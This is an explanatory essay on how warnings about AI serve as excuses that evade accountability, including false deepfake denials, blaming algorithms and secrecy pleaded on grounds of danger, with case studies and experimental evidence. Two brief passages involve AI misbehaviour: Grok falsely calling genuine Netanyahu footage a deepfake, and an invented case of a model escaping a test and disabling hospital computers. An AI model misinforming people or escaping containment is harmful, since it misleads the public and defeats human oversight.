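# How warnings about AI are used to evade accountability

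## What accountability requires and how an AI warning can defeat it

For about a decade, researchers, journalists, governments and technology companies have warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) can produce convincing recordings of events that never happened, that organisations let automated systems decide who gets a loan or keeps a job, and that the most capable models could help someone do serious harm. Much of this is accurate. But once everybody knows that these things can happen, a person in trouble can plausibly claim that one of them has happened.

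Three excuses of this kind recur. A politician caught on tape says the tape is a deepfake, meaning realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. An official says an algorithm made the decision. A company or government says it must keep its records secret or have new powers because AI is so dangerous. Each excuse blocks a different part of what people loosely call accountability, so the word first needs a stricter definition.

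### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, agency or company, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose this narrow definition because he wanted to assess whether European Union institutions were accountable, and he thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions".

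People dispute only the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens disagrees because without possible consequences the actor is only handing out information. Consequences can include a minister having to resign or an official having to explain herself in front of television cameras, as well as fines or prison. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to leave the punishment to parliament.

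The definition also requires that the explanation go to a particular forum that can respond, so an agency that publishes its files has made accountability easier but is not yet accountable. Accountability concerns conduct that has already occurred, so consulting people about future policy is a different activity.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen on what a forum needs to reach a judgement: someone must establish the facts, assign causality and responsibility, apply standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and have the means to impose sanctions. A person who says "It was made by AI" disputes the facts. One who says "The algorithm decided" accepts the facts but disputes the assignment of responsibility. One who says "The danger is too great" can accept both and still deny that this forum may ask, or that the ordinary standards apply.

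### "It was made by AI"

Suppose a genuine recording captures a mayor agreeing to a builder's bribe. When the town council asks for an explanation, she replies that anyone can clone a voice these days. She offers no evidence that the recording is fake, and her claim requires no software or technical skill. The council now has to discuss audio forensics instead of the bribe.

The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) described this move in *Deep Fakes* before there were many examples of it. Most of the harms they surveyed occur when fabricated video or audio persuades people that something false happened. They also described the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fabricated, because the public knows that fabrication is possible. They argue that this dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes,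 since a public made sceptical by warnings doubts authentic recordings as readily as fake ones.

Chesney and Citron distinguished a bare denial from a riskier tactic, in which the accused person makes a fake that seems to contradict the accusation. He is worse off than before if someone exposes the forgery, a risk he avoids by only denying the accusation. They also expected technology to give the forum little help, at least for some years, and quoted the forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought that tools able to tell real from fake conclusively were decades away. They expected supporters of the accused to welcome the doubt, since people tend to read ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already believe.

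A calculation with invented figures shows how a true warning can help a false denial. Suppose that 2 of every 100 recordings like the mayor's are fake, and that every accused politician, guilty or innocent, would call the recording fake. The denial carries no information, so a listener who knows the figures should still think it 98% likely that the recording is genuine. Another listener has often heard that fakes are everywhere, but never how common they are, and guesses 30 in 100. After the same denial, he sees a 30% chance that the mayor is innocent, which is ample for reasonable doubt. Nobody has told him anything false about what the technology can do, but the mayor benefits from his not knowing the base rate.

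The 2019 article based its prediction on reasoning and analogies, chiefly the success of "fake news" as a reply to unwelcome reporting, rather than on measurements. Other researchers have since tested whether the dividend exists in experiments on politicians' false denials.

### "The algorithm decided"

The director of a city housing office wants to shorten its waiting list by a third. The director buys a program that scores applicants, then chooses a cut-off that removes a third of them and strikes off everyone below it. When a family asks why they lost their place, the director answers that the algorithm ranked them too low. The answer is true, but it leaves out the director's decisions to shorten the list, to use the program to do it, and to set the cut-off at that score.

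The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, have a name for this. Agency laundering means obscuring one's responsibility for an outcome by having a technology or process produce it. On their definition an actor launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. The actor is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. The actor sees to it that something else (a process, a person, an organisation) becomes part of the cause of what happens there.
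3. The actor suggests, openly or by implication, that this other thing is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. The arrangement hides how far the actor caused the result.
5. The actor therefore fails to give a proper account of events for which it is responsible.

The simplest illustration involves no computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears a row with the people who teach it. He picks committee members who he knows will vote for abolition, hands them the decision, and afterwards tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided. In a second version, he also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but he delegates because he believes in departmental democracy. The vote and its result are the same. The second head has laundered nothing, because all he did was delegate, and he can explain that decision honestly. The fifth condition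 distinguishes the two cases because the first head is hiding his reasons for delegating.

The same test can be applied to real cases. Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers and dismiss them. When critics objected, the district replied that the model measured students' progress reliably. Even if it did, students' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such test scores. Dismissed teachers also could not get their scores checked, because recalculating one score meant recalculating all of them. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering, but not the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge in that case consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend,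 but he also gave reasons of his own, and the state's supreme court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge may have been rationalising the program's estimate. Even so, he had to give reasons, and a higher court could examine them.

The habit of blaming the machine is older than modern AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four obstacles to accountability in a computerised society: so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible ("many hands"), programmers treat errors as a fact of nature ("bugs"), companies own software without accepting liability for it, and people use the computer as a scapegoat. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the list. She argued that once people have found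 one explanation for a harm, they stop looking for others, and the human part in it shrinks. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is one of the causes but intends nothing. Yet when Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

Machine learning gives people better excuses for blaming the computer. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its makers promised. When a patient whose tumour it missed complains, the makers reply that the error rate is what they said it would be. If that answer fails, they can call the miss a bug, and if that fails too, they can go back to the error rate. They never explain who decided that 94% was good enough.

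Critics of automated decisions have said for years, with good evidence, that these systems are opaque and that even their makers cannot predict them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some learning machines open a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls them well enough to deserve the blame. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether such gaps exist, but they notice that the idea makes a good excuse. For example, a manufacturer sells a robot toy without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, and the toy injures one. The manufacturer then repeats the critics' warning almost word for word, saying that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Praise from sellers also helps people evade accountability. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) says that sellers often market such systems as free of human bias when the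 systems have learned from biased human decisions. A buyer who repeats that claim has met the third condition of laundering.

One argument against these concerns is Masley's, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, that a large company running a program is easier to identify and pressure than thousands of anonymous people, and that its program is easier to correct than they are. That seems right about finding the actor, but it is less convincing about the next stage, in which the forum asks questions. The family knows who the housing director is but still has no explanation, and Cooper and colleagues note that vendors often refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, citing trade secrets.

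### When a person takes the blame for the machine

Blame can also shift from an automated system to a person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. She borrowed the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

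Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. The operators made that mistake because no instrument showed them the level of cooling water. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Elish adds that a clogged pipe had been giving trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. She saw the same pattern forming in 2018, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge.

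A company that sells AI may prefer to blame human error, since that avoids damaging the product's reputation. In 2023 a travel article on Microsoft's site MSN.com recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and advised them to arrive on an empty stomach. Microsoft blamed human error and said that "algorithmic techniques with human review", not an AI system, had produced the text. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings*, an opinion piece, calls this disingenuous, though it admits that outsiders cannot know what happened. Whether an organisation blames a program or a junior employee, the forum should ask who chose the arrangement and what they knew about it.

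### "The danger is too great"

In the third invented case, an AI company's experimental model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers. A parliamentary committee asks for the logs. The company does not deny the incident or its part in it. It says criminals would learn from the logs how to do the same thing, and it sends the committee nothing.

The company may well be right about the criminals, which makes its excuse harder to handle than a false cry of "deepfake". The excuse is also harder to handle than trade secrecy, because a firm that pleads trade secrecy is openly protecting its own interest, while one that pleads danger claims to protect the public. A committee member who insists on an answer then looks reckless, and the more frightening the warnings the public has heard, from this company or others, the more reckless she looks.

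Under Bovens's definition, the company could keep its secret from the criminals and still answer for its conduct, because the forum it must answer to need not be the general public. It could show the logs to a few committee members behind closed doors, or to an inspector with the power to punish. Secrecy exempts the company from accountability only when no forum with any power can see the logs.

Governments can also use the same warning to ask for new powers. Chesney and Citron, who had themselves warned about deepfakes, opposed a general ban partly because officials would have to decide which fakes were harmful, and some would be tempted to prosecute people who had parodied them. A government with such powers could punish people who ask awkward questions as well as avoid answering them.

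### Three questions for every case

Was the claim about AI true? Would it excuse the actor if it were true? What did the actor gain by making it?

Answering the first means separating a general warning from a particular claim. Software can clone a mayor's voice, but it did not do so on this occasion. The warning makes the mayor's false claim believable, but her lie does not make the warning wrong, because the people who issued it said nothing about her.

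Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an outcome when they had some control over it and some knowledge of the likely consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses these conditions for computing. The mayor would have a complete defence if her claim were true. The housing director's claim is true, but it gives him no defence, because he chose the program and set the cut-off knowing that a third of the families would go. The AI company has a partial defence, since the danger it claims, if real, justifies withholding the logs from the newspapers but not from everyone.

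The gain may be an acquittal, a few weeks' delay, a better share price or a new statute. There may also be no gain, if the forum doesn't believe the warning. Attempts and successes need separate counts, because a long list of politicians who have dismissed evidence as a deepfake would not show that the tactic works.

None of the three questions is about whether the actor meant to deceive, which is often what people most want to know. Intent is hard to prove because a liar, a confused person and an honest one may all use the same words. An official may sincerely believe that the program made the decision. In a large organisation, the employee who issues the statement may never have met the engineer who knew better. Elish writes that a person can become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", and Cooper and colleagues say that shifting blame to a system can be strategic or inadvertent.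 Rubel and colleagues leave it open whether anyone can launder agency without meaning to.

Some kinds of evidence bear on motive. The best is a record of what the actor knew beforehand, such as a test report, an internal complaint or an e-mail in which a department head names the committee members he can rely on. Contradictory statements come next. A company that tells customers its system is dependable and tells a court that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour has misled one of them, although it may take more evidence to say which. Court findings carry weight because a court can compel people to produce documents and answer questions under oath. But a judge may find a recording genuine without deciding why the defendant called it fake. The weakest evidence is that the actor gained from the excuse, since honest people also benefit when others believe them. When there is no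 better evidence, it is fairest to describe the excuse's effect and leave the motive open.

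## Politicians who call genuine recordings AI

On 1 September 2025 an Instagram account posted footage of someone throwing things out of an upper-floor window of the White House. An Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal described a small black bag and a long white item. The next day, according to Facilities Dive, the White House press office told reporters that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance while the president was away, and that the bag probably held waste.

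A few hours later, Donald Trump took questions in the Oval Office. Fortune (2025) reports that Peter Doocy of Fox News showed him the clip and that Trump replied it was "probably AI-generated". He said the windows were sealed, bulletproof and about 600 pounds each, and that his wife had been complaining about the lack of fresh air. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The Associated Press asked the White House about the contradiction later that day and got no answer.

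Trump's claim was very probably false, because it contradicted his press office, which had explained what the footage showed without disputing that it was real and had no obvious reason to invent a contractor. If the claim had been true, it would have been a complete answer. But Trump had little to answer for, since a contractor getting rid of rubbish is not a scandal, and it is hard to see what he gained. The press office's statement also does not show what he knew when Doocy asked. He may have sincerely believed that the windows do not open and guessed from that.

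His remark about blaming AI for something "really bad" attracted more attention. An Associated Press analysis in Sentinel Colorado treats it as an endorsement of the practice, though it may have been a joke. It would be a poor strategy to announce, because once a politician has said he will blame AI whenever something bad comes out, his next denial gives people no reason to think the recording is fake.

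Trump had made the claim before, in December 2023, when he said that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, had used AI in a television advertisement to make him look bad. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, the advertisement showed him struggling to pronounce "anonymous" in Montana and calling the Californian town of Paradise "Pleasure". Both had happened in 2018 in front of many witnesses. A few weeks later, the actor Mark Ruffalo shared images that supposedly showed Trump on Jeffrey Epstein's plane. Trump correctly said they were AI, and Ruffalo apologised.

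On the day Trump was asked about the window, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said a video released by Trump's own government was "very likely" to be AI and compared it to a cartoon. The video showed an American strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean, which the US government said had killed 11 people.

### A denial that was probably true

John Waldron, a Democratic state representative from Tulsa, was running for chair of the Oklahoma Democratic Party in June 2025. Days before the vote, a local news outlet published a story about a leaked recording in which a voice like his said that Black people in Tulsa lacked qualified leadership. The party's chair at the time, Alicia Andrews, was the first Black woman to hold the post.

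Two days before the vote, the outlet retracted its story. The Black Wall Street Times (2025) had run the audio through Resemble.ai, a commercial detector whose makers claim an accuracy above 90%, and it classified the voice as synthetic with high confidence. The outlet's staff also examined three clips themselves. One had a flat tone and no audible breathing, which they took as a sign of AI. The other two had realistic pacing, breaths and emotion, which they described as typical of real speech, but they judged those synthetic too. Since they judged clips synthetic both with and without audible breaths, listening for breaths did little to test whether the audio was real.

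The remaining evidence is the detection software, and experts have doubted such tools. In March 2024 the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian told PolitiFact that his group had tried 14 audio detectors and that he could not recommend any of them. Detectors may have improved by the summer of 2025, but voice cloning had improved too. The better evidence for Waldron may be that the outlet withdrew its own story and that Andrews, whose job he was seeking, said Waldron would not say such things. In *New Oklahoma Democratic Party Chair Waldron discusses AI controversy and party plans* (Boblitt, 2025), Waldron said the audio was of terrible quality and easy to challenge. He won in the first round with 57% of the vote.

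Waldron resigned as chair that December, citing personal reasons. Public Radio Tulsa's *Former Oklahoma Democratic Party chair confirms resignation came after AI kissing video* (2026) reports that he later confirmed using AI to make a video of himself kissing a woman who was thinking of running for office. He said he sent it to her by accident. He called it a mistake, and hinted that the incident was connected with the allegedly fake audio and "larger political forces". This doesn't show whether he made the remarks in the recording, since someone who has misused AI can still be the victim of a fake. Voters did not learn why he had resigned until April 2026, by which time he was running for re-election to the legislature.

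### A genuine video that viewers doubted

Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had the opposite problem from politicians who dismiss damaging recordings as AI. In March 2026, during the second week of the war with Iran, he wanted to prove that he was alive, but many people who saw genuine footage of him concluded that he was dead.

*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour day by day. It began on 9 March with unfounded claims that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a military meeting, and someone posted a video, apparently made with AI, of a man resembling him lying on rubble. He gave a press briefing the next day, and users shared a frame from it in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, a common flaw in AI images.

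Fact-checkers quickly showed that what looked like a sixth finger on Netanyahu's hand was the bulge of his palm. But Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the hand had six fingers and called this a classic sign of AI. On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in Jerusalem in which he joked about his death and held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled, and Grok called this video a deepfake too. He posted another video, filmed outdoors, and viewers noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger.

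The evidence that the café video was genuine is strong. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes how the Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent it to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. WITNESS passed it to three independent teams of experts, and none found significant evidence of manipulation. The experts attributed the odd pixels around the coffee cup to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. The detection company GetReal Security found no signs of AI either. Subrahmanian and a colleague got mixed results but showed that the date on the café's till was in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had said. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same room from the previous September.

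It is harder to tell how many people believed that Netanyahu was dead. A monitoring tool counted 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but such a count includes people who were mocking or correcting the rumour. Chowdhury writes that internet users had already made up their minds, which is a fair description of the loudest users but perhaps not of others.

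Governments had helped create the conditions for this. In the autumn of 2025, the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital threats, found that an Israeli-backed campaign was using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. In the group's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), its researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that Netanyahu's trouble proving he was alive shows that the risk "cuts both ways".

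### How much a detector can settle

Detection software alone can't settle arguments over whether a recording is genuine, because what people should believe after a test depends on how common they thought fakes were before it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

Let p be the share of clips of a certain kind that a person believes to be fake, before any test. Let s be the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags. A clip can pass the test in two ways. Either it is genuine and the detector raises no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f), or it is fake and the detector misses it, which has probability p(1 − s). The chance that a clip which passed is genuine is therefore

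(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. A viewer who thinks a fifth of such clips are fake would expect 800 genuine clips and 200 fakes in every 1,000. The detector would pass 760 of the genuine clips and 60 of the fakes, so the probability that a clip that passes is genuine would be 760/820, or about 93%. For a viewer who thinks half are fake, the detector would pass 475 of 500 genuine clips and 150 of 500 fakes, and the probability would fall to 475/625, or 76%. The same result for the same clip would therefore leave the second viewer with more than three times as much doubt, 24% compared with 7%.

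The same reasoning works for a clip that the detector flags. The table gives both results for this imaginary detector.

| Share of clips believed fake | Chance that a clip which passes is genuine | Chance that a flagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 22% |
| 20% | 93% | 78% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 26% | 99% |

A politician does not need to fool a detector to discredit a genuine recording if people already think fakes are common.

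With these figures, a flag is also much stronger evidence than a pass, because the detector misses many fakes but raises few false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 14 (0.7 divided by 0.05), while a pass multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only about 3.2 (0.95 divided by 0.3). The detector would therefore be more useful to a politician in Waldron's position, who needs a clip declared fake, than to one in Netanyahu's, who needs a clip declared real.

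But even a flag can be weak evidence that a recording is fake. If "over 90%" accuracy means that Resemble.ai catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, the chance that a flagged recording is fake depends on how common fakes are. It is 69% if 20% of such recordings are fake, but only 16% if 2% are. This is why the retraction and Andrews's support matter in Waldron's case.

A viewer who is already 90% sure that Netanyahu's café video is fake would think it 26% likely to be genuine after one clean result from the imaginary detector. Three clean results would raise that to 78%, but only if the tests were fully independent, and a good fake may well fool several similar tools in the same way. The café's own photographs are useful because they do not depend on any detector. To dismiss them, she would have to suppose that the café took part in the deception.

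A viewer's estimate of how many clips are fake should also depend on where the clips come from. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, asks for much stronger proof that a video is AI-generated when it comes from an official government account than when it is a random TikTok video. A viewer who applies the proportion of fakes in her social media feed to a prime minister's official account starts with too high a figure. But if half of all anonymous political recordings were fake, a listener would be right to think that one that had passed the test still had a 24% chance of being fake.

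### Does the excuse win support?

The cases cannot show whether calling a recording fake helps a politician, because nobody knows what voters would have thought if Trump or Waldron had kept quiet. An experiment can compare how people respond to a denial and to silence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five such experiments, conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, after a pilot in August 2020.

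Each participant learned about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some read a transcript and others watched a video of about ten seconds. They then saw either no reply or one that the researchers had written for the politician. In the "informational uncertainty" version, the politician said that the story was false and that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. In the "oppositional rallying" version, he blamed opponents who would say anything to hurt him and appealed to his supporters' loyalty. In replies shown to participants who had watched the video, he called it a deepfake. All participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

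Both replies worked against written reports. Pooling four of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that informational uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and oppositional rallying by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium-sized effect.) In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read one. The researchers had expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party. It did raise support most there, by 0.28, but it also raised support by 0.17 among members of the other party. Most of the change among the other party's members was from strong disagreement to disagreement, which probably wins few votes.

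Video was much harder to explain away than text. In three out of four tests, calling a genuine video a deepfake had no significant effect on support. The exception was oppositional rallying in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this exception. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. The midterm elections had just taken place, so partisan feeling was strong, and the participants came from a different survey company. The data cannot separate these explanations. The wording also differed between text and video. A politician can deny a written report just by saying it is untrue, but calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody took the trouble to make it.

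It is less clear why the replies worked. The evidence that they made people doubt the story is mixed. Belief did not change significantly in the first, second and fourth experiments. In the fifth, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% among those who saw no reply to about 35% among those who read either one. Schiff and colleagues think that some people may also have liked a politician who looked strong or took on the media. The replies did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

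The third experiment raises a more serious problem for the idea of a liar's dividend. It compared claims of informational uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If "I never said that" works about as well as "you can't trust anything these days", most of the benefit may come from lying in general, which politicians could do long before AI, rather than from public knowledge of fakes. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but add that an age of fakes may also have made plain denials more effective, which their design could not test.

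In the second experiment, some participants read the politician's reply followed by a fact-check that rejected it, and among them the gain in support disappeared. *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson's short brief on the study, concludes that fact-checks are a viable defence. That is plausible, but the gain in this comparison was only 0.08 and barely significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. Participants also read the fact-check straight after the lie. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, by the study's own researchers (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), warns that some people are unwilling to look for fact-checks or to trust those who write them.

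### Why a German experiment found a gain for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, three psychologists at the University of Würzburg, thought it was too early to be reassured by the result on video. Their paper, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, points out that participants had found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. Deepfakes had also become more realistic since 2022, and the public had heard more about them.

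At the beginning of 2024, German participants in an experiment watched a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators, a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, speaking with slurred words and long pauses. They were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Finally, they rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7 and said whether they thought the video was technically manipulated.

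Both politicians scored far higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. The Texan scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the Connecticut politician scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants who had read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, though for the Connecticut politician their ratings only reached about the middle of the scale, labeled "undecided".

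The gap in leadership ratings is roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues measured. Using an apology as the only comparison does not seem to explain a gap this large. A politician who confesses looks worse than one who says nothing, but the American experiment with text also had an apology group, and the gap there was small.

What the politician was apologising for may explain more. Someone who apologises for an offensive remark may come across as decent, but someone who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted to being unfit for the job, and the Würzburg participants were rating fitness, on scales such as unreliable to reliable. The scores fit this reading. Both politicians scored close to 4, the neutral midpoint, after the deepfake claim and near 3 after the apology. Compared with staying silent, the claim may have gained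 them nothing and the apology may have lowered their ratings by about a point. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw a silent politician, and they suggest adding one.

The study's analysis of the mechanism supports this. On average, the deepfake claim scored 1.22 points higher than the apology. Participants' belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of that difference.

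The participants were also unusually open to persuasion. They had never heard of the politicians, could not vote for them and had no party loyalty to protect, so they had little to go on except the politician's statement and a clip in a foreign language. Slurred speech is also ambiguous evidence, because the speaker may be ill or tired, or someone may have slowed the footage down, whereas an offensive sentence is hard to mishear. The sample was small and young. Of the 226 people who finished, the researchers excluded 44 for careless answers. Most of the remaining 182 were students, and the average age was about 30. Because the gap was so large, the sample's make-up is a bigger concern than its size.

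The German result is good evidence that viewers can be led to doubt a genuine video, at least when they know nothing about the speaker and the footage is open to interpretation. It is not evidence that a politician caught on video does better by calling it a deepfake than by saying nothing. The American experiments are more relevant to that question and mostly found no gain, but they ended in 2022. A better test would show current voters a video of a politician they know, and compare the deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology.

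The comparison with an apology still matters because politicians used to respond to a damaging tape by apologising. In 2016, after a recording emerged of Trump talking about touching women without their consent, he apologised "if anyone was offended". In the Sentinel Colorado analysis, Hany Farid, the forensics expert who co-founded GetReal Security, cites that episode as an example from a time when a politician could not simply call the evidence fake. If voters now punish politicians for apologising but not for denying, a well-advised politician who knows a recording is genuine will deny it.

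### When nobody can give a verdict

A fact-check can cancel the benefit of a lie only if someone can show that it is a lie. In several disputes, experts have been unable to do so.

In April 2023 a 26-second recording leaked in which a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu seemed to accuse his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. He called it machine-generated, and the experts whom journalists consulted could not say whether it was real. Later that year a grainy video appeared to show a politician from Taiwan's ruling party entering a hotel with a woman. Other politicians defended him by saying it was AI, and in January 2024 it was still unclear whether they were right. Neither denial can be treated as a lie or as the truth. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on AI and democracy, expects more such denials because politicians copy what they see others get away with. He calls this "a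 contagion effect" and compares it to the spread of false claims about rigged elections.

Forensic analysis may settle little even when it finds no sign of manipulation, as a 2026 case in Michigan shows. In an audio clip that circulated there, a voice attributed to Jeremy Moss, a Jewish state senator, said that the main purpose of his campaign was to help Israel. Moss said that someone had manipulated or fabricated the clip, and that it played on an old slur about Jews and divided loyalty. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Jewish World Review, forensic specialists found no evidence of AI or manipulation but could not establish who had made the recording. A listener who thinks such clips are often fake, and who knows that detectors miss some fakes, can reasonably still doubt this one. Moss may be telling the truth, and if he is, the specialists' finding has made his situation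 worse.

The specialists had no one who could say where the clip came from. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now assume somebody will call their most damaging footage AI, so they have experts confirm that it is real before any dispute arises.

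## Tesla's lawyers and the deepfake defence in court

In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, might be deepfakes. That claim is riskier in a lawsuit than in a political campaign because a judge can order people to answer questions about where a recording came from, whereas nobody could make the people who circulated the Michigan clip do so.

The case arose from a 2018 crash in California that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, while his Tesla was driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. His family sued. Interaksyon's *Elon, or deepfake?* (2023) reports that they wanted to question Musk under oath about his statements on Autopilot's safety and abilities. The Daily Beast quotes one from 2016, in which Musk said that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person. Right now." A driver who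 believed that would have less reason to watch the road. Tesla said Huang had ignored the car's warnings and was playing a video game on his phone.

Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details. According to Boing Boing's *Judge deeply troubled by Tesla's claim Elon isn't liable for things he says because he is so famous* (2023), they also told the court that Tesla could neither admit nor deny the authenticity of statements from nearly ten years because Musk, like many public figures, is the subject of many deepfakes.

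People had made deepfakes of Musk, but Tesla's lawyers did not say that any of the family's recordings was one. Tesla was better placed than almost anyone to find out, since it could have asked the people who organised or attended the events. The word "deepfake" dates only from 2017, so proof that the 2016 recording was online in 2016 would have strongly suggested that it was genuine.

Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling". She wrote that Musk and others in his position could say whatever they liked in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). She tentatively ordered him to be interviewed under oath for up to three hours in a pre-trial deposition. California judges almost always finalise such rulings with few major changes, according to Popular Science's *Tesla lawyers argued Elon Musk Autopilot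 statements might be manipulated with deepfake tech*.

Pennypacker did not need to decide whether the recordings were genuine, because she could have Musk asked under oath whether he had made the statements. Musk could still say that he did not remember. But the family's lawyers could then ask whether he had any reason to think a recording was fake, and a knowingly false answer would be perjury.

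Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury decided whether the recordings were genuine or whether Autopilot had caused the crash. If the deepfake argument had worked, Musk would have avoided the deposition. Making the argument doesn't prove that Tesla set out to disown his words, since company lawyers routinely try to keep chief executives from testifying, and this may have been just another objection.

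### Two defendants from the Capitol riot

Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Gizmodo's *January 6 Rioter Tried to Use Deepfake Argument To Toss Aside Evidence* reports that his lawyer questioned an FBI agent about deepfakes. The lawyer argued that prosecutors could not prove that an image of Reffitt, with what looked like a holster at his waist, was unaltered. BuzzFeed News' *The Defense In The First Jan. 6 Trial's Closing Argument* reports that the defence told the jury in closing that the video could not be trusted, that Reffitt's son and a former member of his militant group were unreliable witnesses, and that Reffitt himself was given to empty talk.

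The jury convicted Reffitt. Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show what they thought of the deepfake argument. They had also heard two people who knew him testify against him, and may not have needed the image to convict.

Another defendant, Joshua Doolin, raised the possibility of deepfakes before his trial to try to keep the jury from seeing a video from the internet. LexisNexis' *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?*, written before the judge ruled on the request, sets out the prosecutors' answer. They agreed that the technology existed, but pointed to distinctive details in the video that matched footage from the Capitol's surveillance cameras and police body cameras. A forger would have had to match all of that footage. The prosecutors said Doolin's argument went to the video's "weight", not its "admissibility".

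### How a recording reaches a jury

The judge decides whether a piece of evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it at all. Its weight is how far the jury should believe it.

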